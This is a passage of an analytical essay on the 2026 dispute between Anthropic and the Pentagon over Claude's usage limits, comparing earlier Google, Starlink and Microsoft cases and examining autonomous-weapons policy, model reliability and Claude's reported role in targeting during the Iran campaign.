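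Politics explains the government's punishment of Anthropic better than it explains the failure to reach a deal. Trump called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and an official told Axios that the problem with Amodei was "ideological". In an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information published in March, Amodei told staff that the department disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. Yet Michael kept negotiating throughout. In the court's view, one set of officials was working towards a contract while Hegseth and Trump separately prepared a public penalty. The court thought officials might well have "quietly made a deal" after imposing the penalty.

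Michael's disclosures also show that he held stock in xAI, a rival of Anthropic, according to The Next Web. The stock is a reason to want independent evidence for his account of Anthropic, though it does not prove that the shares affected how he bargained.

The disagreement over purchased data and the question of interpretation largely explain why the negotiation failed. The parties could have written a narrow ban on weapons that select and engage targets on their own, and deferred the rest until the models improved. They could not defer the data question because the data was already on sale and Claude could already analyse it.

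### Talks after the break

Amodei received Michael's hopeful email on the morning of 4 March. At 8:48 that evening, Anthropic received Hegseth's formal letter of designation, dated the day before. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that he saw "no choice but to challenge it in court". He argued that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, which was much narrower than Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Trump told Politico that he had fired Anthropic "like dogs".

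Some officials still wanted Claude for warfighting and cyber defence, and in late March sources on both sides told Axios that a deal was still possible. Hegseth still insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic's relations with other parts of the government improved first. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to use it. The court found this hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a saboteur.

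By mid-June a new dispute between Anthropic and the administration had interrupted the thaw and taken some of the company's models offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described officials arranging meetings with the company to repair the damage. Those talks concerned security against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), not the two red lines. By early July the company was close to an agreement to restore access to a restricted model.

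In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This case was separate from the one Anthropic had won in August. As of early October, neither side had announced a settlement of the original dispute or a new contract for Claude.

### The phase-out of Claude

Replacing Claude took longer than the government had planned. Trump and Hegseth had allowed six months, which ended in late August. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its leaders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days (by 1 September) and to write the ban into contracts with defence companies. The district court blocked the government's measures on 26 March but left the department free to switch lawfully to other suppliers, so the replacement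 work could continue regardless of the court case.

The military meanwhile kept using Claude. Anthropic's complaint cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude in an attack on Iran within hours of Trump's order. In late March, Axios described the military's use of Claude in that war as extensive.

On 10 September, after both deadlines had passed, Michael told reporters that the move off Anthropic was "about 90%" complete. He said the department had transferred all the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System "months ago" and would finish the rest by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain what the percentage measured. If it measured users, the systems hardest to convert could still have been running Claude.

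The department then said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, as the BBC reported on 5 October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on the BBC's report, put the delay at about two months and attributed it to the number of systems that contained Claude. The delay was closer to five weeks if measured from the end of August to the date of the BBC's report. The media reports of continuing trouble that Toh and Mullins cited in October may date from before the last systems changed over. Or the department may have stopped using Claude but not yet removed it from everything its contractors built.

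Michael told reporters in September that the transition had "been great". By his account, soldiers on Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He also acknowledged that, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic, the department had made a mistake in relying on a single model.

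## Earlier disputes: Google, Starlink and Microsoft

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", in the statement reprinted as *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Other companies had refused military customers before. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on a Pentagon drone programme. In 2022 SpaceX chief Elon Musk refused to extend the company's Starlink satellite internet service for a Ukrainian attack, and in 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli intelligence unit. The customers had very different amounts of warning, and "veto" describes some of these refusals much better than others.

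### The argument from civilian and military authority

The case against vendors' limits rests on four premises:

1. Elected leaders, and the officials and officers under them, answer to the public for the use of force.
2. Vendors do not.
3. A vendor's restriction can bind in an emergency, when nobody has time to renegotiate it.
4. Other arms suppliers do not choose the military's targets.

People who make this argument conclude that vendors should not restrict any lawful military use of their products. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) gives most of the reasoning. The article lists radar, jet engines and GPS among the technologies that private industry supplied without any "corporate veto power over military use". Parnell, the Pentagon spokesman, stressed emergencies, saying that accepting all lawful purposes would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations",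 Breaking Defense reported.

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, takes the argument further. He told Fortune (2026) that he follows the government's decisions about whom he can sell to, and that any other position moves towards executives having "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". Taken literally, this would rule out declining a contract as well as limiting one. But according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he also thought somebody with a more tactful approach could probably have obtained "something equivalent to those policies". If he is right, the Pentagon's objection was not entirely one of principle, because asking tactfully would not make a private veto more legitimate.

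Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the military be unable to carry out the decision without the vendor. Otherwise, the vendor's refusal does not stop the decision from taking effect, as a veto would. How far the military depends on the vendor varies from case to case.

The comparison with older suppliers also has a weakness. A company that makes jet engines loses control of them on delivery, whereas a satellite operator or cloud company supplies its service continuously and can stop. The comparison is therefore a good reason to want vendors to give up the ability to cut off service, but a weaker reason to want them to agree to every use beforehand. Anthropic already resembled the engine maker in this respect, since it had no backdoor into the Claude models that the military was running.

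### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. Google joined it in September 2017 through the contractor ECS Federal. Google's executives played the work down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018). Because Google did not end the contract early, the Pentagon had about nine months to find a replacement. The Pentagon lost the help of a leading AI company, which stayed wary of defence work for some years, but the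 programme continued with Palantir as a supplier.

Pichai then published limits on Google's future work, which any military buyer could read before approaching the company. According to Data Center Dynamics, he ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms".

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). By May 2026 it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". About 600 employees, and later around a thousand, signed a letter opposing the deal, but management went ahead. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026)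 attributes employees' reduced influence partly to layoffs and to Google's closure of many internal mailing lists. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage".

Google deleted its pledge after less than seven years and needed nobody's permission to do so. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly asks why voters should trust Anthropic when it could change its mind tomorrow. That is a good reason not to rely on corporate policy to protect the public from surveillance or autonomous weapons. But such a policy doesn't give a company a veto over the Pentagon, even while it lasts. The Pentagon could buy from other companies while Google's pledge was in force, and Google eventually accepted the Pentagon's terms.

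Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Maven during the protests, wrote that he was sympathetic to Anthropic's position, "More so than I was to Google's in 2018", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). In comments Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, he objected that no current language model belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, a military judgement he was well placed to make. He did not say that vendors should run operations.

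### Starlink and the attack near Crimea

The Starlink case comes closest to Hegseth's idea of a private veto. Musk acknowledged refusing what Snopes (2023) describes as an emergency request from Ukraine to activate Starlink coverage around Crimea for a September 2022 attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. The first widely read account, Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, wrongly said that Musk had ordered coverage disabled to stop the attack, a claim Isaacson later withdrew. According to The Washington Post's correction, which ABC 17 News quotes, Musk had disabled coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast before the attack began, and the Ukrainians asked him to activate it when they discovered this.

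Some witnesses still dispute the correction and told the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda that Musk had switched the service off during the attack, according to Euromaidan Press's *Elon Musk indeed thwarted Ukrainian attack on Crimea by blocking Starlink*. These witnesses could be honestly mistaken, because an operator who loses contact with a drone cannot easily tell whether someone has cut the signal or the drone has crossed an existing coverage boundary.

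Musk had no military contract at the time. SpaceNews reported that SpaceX paid for some of the service itself and provided the rest under an agreement with USAID, the US government's civilian aid agency. Neither arrangement gave the Pentagon a contractual right to demand coverage near Crimea.

In a talk reported by The Kyiv Independent, Musk gave two reasons for refusing. He said US sanctions barred him from turning on the connection in Crimea without government approval, and that Ukraine was "asking us to take part in a major act of war". He added that he would have acted on a presidential directive. If the sanctions did apply, the US government had imposed the restriction and could have lifted it. The authority argument applies much more strongly to his second reason, because he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons and acted on his own estimate of that risk.

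Mind.ua's *Musk refused to turn on Starlink satellite Internet in Crimea* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukraine had to change its plan to send a naval drone carrying explosives at Russian ships. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2023), senators wrote that Musk's reported decision had given "de facto protection" to Russian forces that continued to attack Ukrainian cities. That may overstate the decision's effect, since nobody knows whether the attack would have succeeded.

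Reuters later reported a more serious incident in an investigation that Insurance Journal (2025) republished. Three people familiar with the order said that around 30 September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim had trouble hitting targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav "failed" as a result, although Ukraine later retook the town.

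SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without identifying an error, and Musk had written months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." Reuters could not establish why he gave the order or exactly how long the outage lasted. The evidence for the outage is good, because two named witnesses in the area described losing their connections. The evidence that Musk ordered it comes from unnamed people. If they are right, he cut off a service that soldiers were using in battle, which is different from refusing to extend it to a new area.

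Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, concluded from the Crimea refusal that commercial systems are "not something we can rely upon in wartime" without assurances that they will be available, according to PBS's *Elon Musk’s refusal to provide Starlink support for Ukraine attack in Crimea*. Andrew Hunter, his head of acquisition, said the Air Force buys technology expecting to use it in combat when necessary. But Kendall also said that the Air Force and other parts of the department had bought Starlink services under several contracts without trouble, according to a second SpaceNews report.

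General James Dickinson, then head of US Space Command, suggested the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from 1952, as a model (GovExec (2024)). Under that programme, airlines agree in peacetime to make aircraft available in a crisis. Kendall and Dickinson wanted companies to commit before a war, which leaves a company free to refuse while the military still has time to find another supplier. In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed an agreement with SpaceX to pay for Starlink coverage in Ukraine.

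### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute began with a use that its published terms prohibited. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence's Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit had reportedly begun doing so in 2022 because its own systems could not hold the calls of a whole population. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) states that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025.

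Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August and said that its standard terms "prohibit this type of usage" (Microsoft (2025)). On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for the unit. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer to our customers." Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

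Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes the Israeli defence ministry as an ordinary commercial customer. The terms included an acceptable use policy that forbids helping anyone conduct mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had a written limit but enforced it only after years of use. According to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, the Guardian also reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had met the unit's commander in 2021 and promised him a separate area of Azure. If he did, the unit might have thought it had the company's approval, though a promise of storage would not have allowed it to store whatever it wanted.

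Microsoft could not easily check The Guardian's reporting because, to protect customers' privacy, it searched only its own business records and did not look at the ministry's data. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. Anthropic had similar difficulty checking how Claude was used on classified networks.

The unit had time to prepare. Seven weeks passed between The Guardian's article and Microsoft's announcement, and the company notified Israeli officials late in the week before the announcement, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Microsoft says it also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data before losing access (The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some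 Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*), and that the army's operational capabilities had not been harmed.

Others thought the damage was greater. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that moving to another provider would take time and effort, and that intelligence analysis used to prepare strikes in Gaza might become less efficient in the short term. It did not expect the move to paralyse the unit. An opinion article, the Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, claimed that the decision had already affected signals intelligence and warned that command systems could be next. Neither account is neutral, because armies have reason to hide damage and the article argued for Israeli control of the country's cloud systems. Since the unit had prepared and alternatives were available, the damage was most likely modest and temporary.

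By May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to a summary of a report by Globes. Both companies serve the Israeli government under an agreement called Project Nimbus, which regulates how the government uses their servers. Microsoft had no such agreement. The Israel Democracy Institute article expresses doubt that Nimbus solves the problem, because Amazon's and Google's acceptable use clauses still apply.

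The ease of switching providers also limited what Microsoft achieved. The company stopped taking part in the surveillance, but press reports at the time said the data was going to a competitor. If the unit could continue elsewhere, Microsoft could not stop the programme, and Palestinians may have gained little privacy from its decision.

### Refusal, advance limits and cut-off

The authority argument fails against a company that declines a contract, because declining to help officials is different from giving them orders. After Google left Maven, officials still decided which areas to watch and whom to strike, but without Google's help. In The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, the interviewee accepts that Amodei does not get to decide when autonomous lethal weapons are ready for use, and thinks the Pentagon may reasonably reject usage restrictions. But the interviewee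 argues that when the two sides can't agree, the normal result is that they stop doing business.

Congress has passed laws, such as the Defense Production Act, that let the government compel companies in particular circumstances. Hegseth threatened to use that act against Anthropic. Such laws would have little purpose if every contractor already had a duty to accept whatever terms officials offered, which counts against a reply Luckey could make, that a company should not turn down its own elected government. The courts have since considered the separate question of how far the law protects a vendor that refuses.

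The argument is strongest against a vendor that cuts off service during an operation. In the reported Kherson shutdown, soldiers lost communications during an advance and had no time to replace them. The person who gave the order would not have to answer to Ukrainian voters for the result. Microsoft also withdrew services during a war, but its customer had weeks to copy the data and find another provider. Whether the customer has time to replace the service therefore matters more than whether fighting is under way.

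Limits that a vendor sets in advance are harder to judge. If the limit is clear, a commander can plan to use something else for the prohibited task. By the corrected account, the Crimean boundary existed before the attack, but Isaacson wrote that the Ukrainians had thought they had coverage, so for them it had much the same effect as a cut-off. A vague limit creates a similar risk if the vendor has to interpret it during an operation, which is close to what Michael feared when he imagined phoning Anthropic during a missile attack.

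A buyer that dislikes a known limit can also switch to another vendor. In March 2026 the judge in Anthropic's case wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*). The department stopped using it, but that took about seven months.

That delay supports the main counterargument, that a buyer cannot switch quickly when it depends on one or two suppliers. Ukraine had no equivalent to Starlink in 2022, and an analyst told Reuters in 2025 that no existing system could replace it. During a quarrel with Trump that year, Musk threatened to decommission the SpaceX spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then retracted the threat. Lori Garver, a former deputy administrator of NASA, responded that the government needed "some contractual assurances" against a cut-off.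 Marcus Willett, a former deputy head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said governments have to think through what it means to depend on one or a few dominant providers.

Having several suppliers helps the Pentagon only if they don't all impose the same limit. If every leading AI developer had adopted Anthropic's red lines, the Pentagon could have changed vendors and still been barred from the same uses. Together the companies would have had something close to a veto, even though each had only declined to sell. Instead, in 2026 Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted broad terms, and Anthropic was the exception.

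Yotam Berger, a doctoral researcher at Stanford Law School who once worked for Israel's deputy state attorney, thinks companies can be a useful check on surveillance. He argues that courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and he doubts that security agencies will restrain themselves after a failure such as the one before the Hamas attack of October 2023. But he says a company that stores a security agency's data must be "extraordinarily cautious" before cutting off access, and he suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions. He also asks whether a company that objects to surveillance on its cloud should worry about the same agency's use of Word or Excel.

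A government can also reduce its dependence by paying for spare capacity. Poland uses Starlink alongside other military and commercial satellite systems. Its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, said that in wartime "you want redundancy", even though it costs more. The Pentagon similarly brought eight companies onto its classified networks in May 2026. Until it had alternatives, its dependence on Claude gave Anthropic's refusal more weight than Google's had in 2018. But Anthropic had disclosed its limits in advance and could not switch Claude off. The authority argument gave officials a good reason to reject those limits and buy elsewhere, but it was not evidence that Anthropic had tried to take command.

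The two sides could in principle have kept the limits and removed the risk of an interruption. A contract could state the prohibited uses and, like an ordinary defence contract, require the vendor to keep working during a dispute. The vendor could terminate only after giving the military enough notice to replace the product. Commanders could then rely on the model in an emergency, but the vendor could not stop a prohibited use while it was happening.

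## Autonomous weapons and the argument from unreliability

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models make too many mistakes, whereas he opposed mass domestic surveillance even by a model that made none. The Pentagon already had a procedure, Directive 3000.09, for deciding whether such a weapon is fit for use, so officials could reasonably ask what a vendor's limit adds. The answer depends on how strict the directive is and whether Amodei was right about the models' reliability.

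### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense first issued its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012, and the latest public version took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. This includes a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons more narrowly, as "those that take humans out of the loop entirely", so Anthropic might accept a supervised gun that the Pentagon counts as autonomous.

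A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank candidates and time the shot. The operator may select a group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

With either kind of weapon, the directive requires that people keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says this does not require manual control. A commander can assess the area, decide to launch the weapon and then let it operate alone. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither version of the directive makes clear which level is appropriate. Some flexibility makes sense, since a crew under missile attack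 has seconds to act and the planner of a drone strike may have hours. But violations of such a vague standard are hard to prove.

The testing rules require engineers to check the hardware and software against their requirements, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. If the weapon contains AI, testers must also confirm that staff can quickly reprogram it. Later software changes require further tests to confirm that the safety features still work.

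Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon, based on its design, test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the three officials check the test results, the operators' training and a full legal review. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment restarts the process.

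Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against equipment;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

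These weapons must still meet the rules on testing and human judgment. For others, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the text does not extend that waiver to testing. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms.

None of this bans fully autonomous weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS while the 2012 version was in force, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon nonetheless believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to think the department was stockpiling them.

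The senior review may also be used less often than its detailed rules suggest. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department had not required any weapon to go through it as of March 2019, and that a spokesperson declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons. One reason may be that a weapon's category depends on how the military intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they could act fully autonomously, so only policy keeps an operator in the decision. A policy change could remove the operator without any change to the weapon, though the directive would then require a senior review unless another exception applied.

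### The revision ordered in 2026

Because the directive is internal policy, the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons. Another law requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed.

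In his national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. Annual reviews suit a technology that changes this quickly, but they also give the department a regular opportunity to loosen the rules.

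Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update to the autonomous weapons policy could endanger US troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. No proposed text was public for him to object to. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the existing policy.

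The update was still pending when Just Security published its article in late July, and no revised version appeared to be public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or finished a version it has not released. The result also matters to OpenAI, whose agreement ties its limit on autonomous weapons to existing law and policy.

The department is preparing to buy many more uncrewed systems. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Drones that choose their own targets often need the senior review, unlike those that attack only what their operators select, so the three reviewing officials will probably face more cases and more pressure to decide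 them quickly.

### How strong the reliability argument is

Amodei argued that frontier models make errors that would put troops and civilians at risk, and that without proper oversight fully autonomous weapons could not exercise "the critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. Even if engineers fixed the errors, the weapons could still lack this judgment. For example, a weapon might identify every tank correctly and still fail to detect that one crew was trying to surrender.

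Amodei gave no error rate for either part and did not say what test result would change his mind. His claim also cannot be checked against a public combat record. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of April 2026 there was no public evidence that the department was using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The claim therefore rests largely on Anthropic's knowledge of its own product.

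That knowledge deserves some weight because companies usually have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their products can do, and Anthropic was risking a large customer by admitting a weakness. Its limits were also motivated by the company's founding purpose. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, had no such stake in Anthropic and agreed with Amodei about current language models.

A language model would probably be difficult to approve under the department's own standards. Under the ethical principles incorporated in the directive, an AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test it within those uses throughout its life. Developers build frontier models to handle almost any request, so testers would first have to narrow the task considerably. The directive also calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. A language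 model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer. These difficulties are reasons to expect a long approval process, but they do not establish how often Claude would choose the wrong target.

Amodei's argument applies to frontier models, not to the narrower autonomous software that recognises a missile or steers a drone towards a target its operator has chosen. It also concerns the models of February 2026, which developers have since replaced. A limit based on reliability has to be checked against each new generation of models. Otherwise, it becomes a permanent ban that stays in place even if the models become reliable enough.

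The joint research on reliability that Anthropic offered the department would have made technical sense, because Anthropic can retrain Claude while the military has the sensors, the test ranges and the knowledge of how an enemy tries to deceive a weapon. Using the results, the two sides could have replaced the ban with an agreed test that a model must pass before the military could use it in a particular weapon.

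### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a hypothetical weapon patrols an area containing 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them hostile. Its software detects 95% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which gives 95 correct detections and 198 false alarms. If the weapon attacked everything it flagged, about two in three of its attacks would hit the wrong vehicle, and it would still fail to detect five hostile ones.

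The result is so poor because hostile vehicles are rare in this area. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were hostile, the same software would correctly flag 4,750 of them and raise 100 false alarms, so about 98% of its attacks would be correct. A model's test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety in a weapon unless the test resembles the place where the weapon will operate. This is a good reason for the directive's rule that a substantially different environment requires a new review.

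Human review can remove many of the false alarms, but the number depends on the reviewers. The table compares three cases, and the rates it uses for the reviewers are also invented.

| What happens to the 293 flagged vehicles | Correct attacks | Mistaken attacks | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon attacks all of them | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| Reviewers reject 90% of false alarms and 5% of hostile vehicles | 90 | 20 | 18% |
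| Reviewers reject half of the false alarms and no hostile vehicles | 95 | 99 | 51% |

Reviewers might achieve the second result if they could check each vehicle against fresh video from another angle. The third result is more likely if they see only the image that the software misclassified. If they approve everything, the result is the same as having no review. They cannot catch the five hostile vehicles the software missed, because it never shows them those vehicles.

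Spending five minutes on each of the 293 vehicles would take about 24 hours of staff time, while spending thirty seconds on each would take less than two and a half hours. A commander in a hurry could choose the shorter review, which would keep a human in the decision but lose most of the benefit of having one.

### The department's reply

Officials reply that the department tests its own weapons and takes responsibility for using them. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop in 2023 that the directive was meant to let the department field autonomous weapons "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, and that a human is always in the loop. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it.

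The calculation above supports part of this reply. Anthropic knows how Claude behaves, but the risk also depends on the sensors, the munition, the area and the proportion of hostile targets in it. A model that would be too dangerous to use over a city might be acceptable against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea. Only the military knows all of these facts about a planned use, so it can judge the complete weapon better than a vendor can.

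But the reply works only if the testing takes place. Hegseth's January memorandum lists testing among the possible "blockers" to rapid adoption, and his Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, which include the directive's testing rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not legislated on the reliability of the AI models the department uses. The board may therefore be able to waive testing that the Deputy Secretary's urgent-need waiver would leave in place. Hegseth did not single out autonomous weapons for waivers, but the department says little about individual reviews, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if the board waived testing for these weapons.

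Emil Michael has a role in both processes. He chairs the board, whose job is to remove delays, and as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering he is one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. He can weigh speed against safety, as senior officials often have to, but he is not an independent check on the board's work.

Hegseth's order to deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of release would also be difficult to apply to a weapon that contained a language model. Replacing the model with a new version would be a software change that needs testing, and perhaps a change of algorithm large enough to need a new senior review. The department could avoid this conflict by exempting weapons from the 30-day rule, but the memorandum does not do so.

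Trump's June memorandum somewhat strengthens the department's case. It requires rigorous testing and, according to Small Wars Journal's summary, aims to make AI "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". According to the same summary, commanders remain personally accountable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance by AI. The summary does not mention accountability for a weapon that hits the wrong target. Such accountability would come after the attack, whereas testing can prevent the mistake.

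### Claude and target selection in Iran

Both Anthropic's limit and the directive's senior review concern weapons that attack without a further human decision. In the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the military used Claude at an earlier stage. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior US officials said that the Maven Smart System had identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to attack them. Claude was one of the AI tools inside Maven. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

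Accounts differ on how close this came to selecting targets. Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, write that Claude and other tools helped generate "points of interest". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) describes a system that generates targets, ranks them by strategic importance and helps match them with weapons. A point of interest might need much more human work before an attack than a ranked target with a suggested weapon, which may need only approval. The public reports do not show how much of either task Claude performed.

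Software can propose and rank targets for a semi-autonomous weapon without making it autonomous, as long as an operator selects the targets. The directive does not cover planning software that the department considers separate from a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this exclusion is out of date, and that the software a force uses to get from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the department would have to treat a system such as Maven more like a weapon.

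Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April, an average of one every 86 seconds on the first day and roughly 340 a day over the whole period. The quality of review matters because the command had to make so many decisions. These rates do not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, since many people can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war.

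Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of military AI, warned that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp". Shanahan expected some officers to use any time AI saves them to make more decisions instead of spending longer on each one. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked at a Stanford University workshop in June.

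Amodei defended this use of Claude, telling Bloomberg that he wanted the United States to be more effective militarily because strength deters wars, and that policy had to stay "in the hands of the military decision makers". His position fits the narrow limit he had negotiated. But his own argument implies that if a model is too unreliable to attack by itself, its proposals need to be checked carefully, and Anthropic's red line did not specify how carefully.

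### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from just over 150 to more than 170, most of them children. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Two people confirmed the preliminary finding of US responsibility to The Washington Post, in a story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, Central Command had relied on target coordinates based on old data.

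Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that people familiar with the matter blamed humans rather than AI. Public information showed that a school stood on a former military base, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. This is the weak form of review in the illustrative calculation, where the reviewer has the same bad data as the system that proposed the target.

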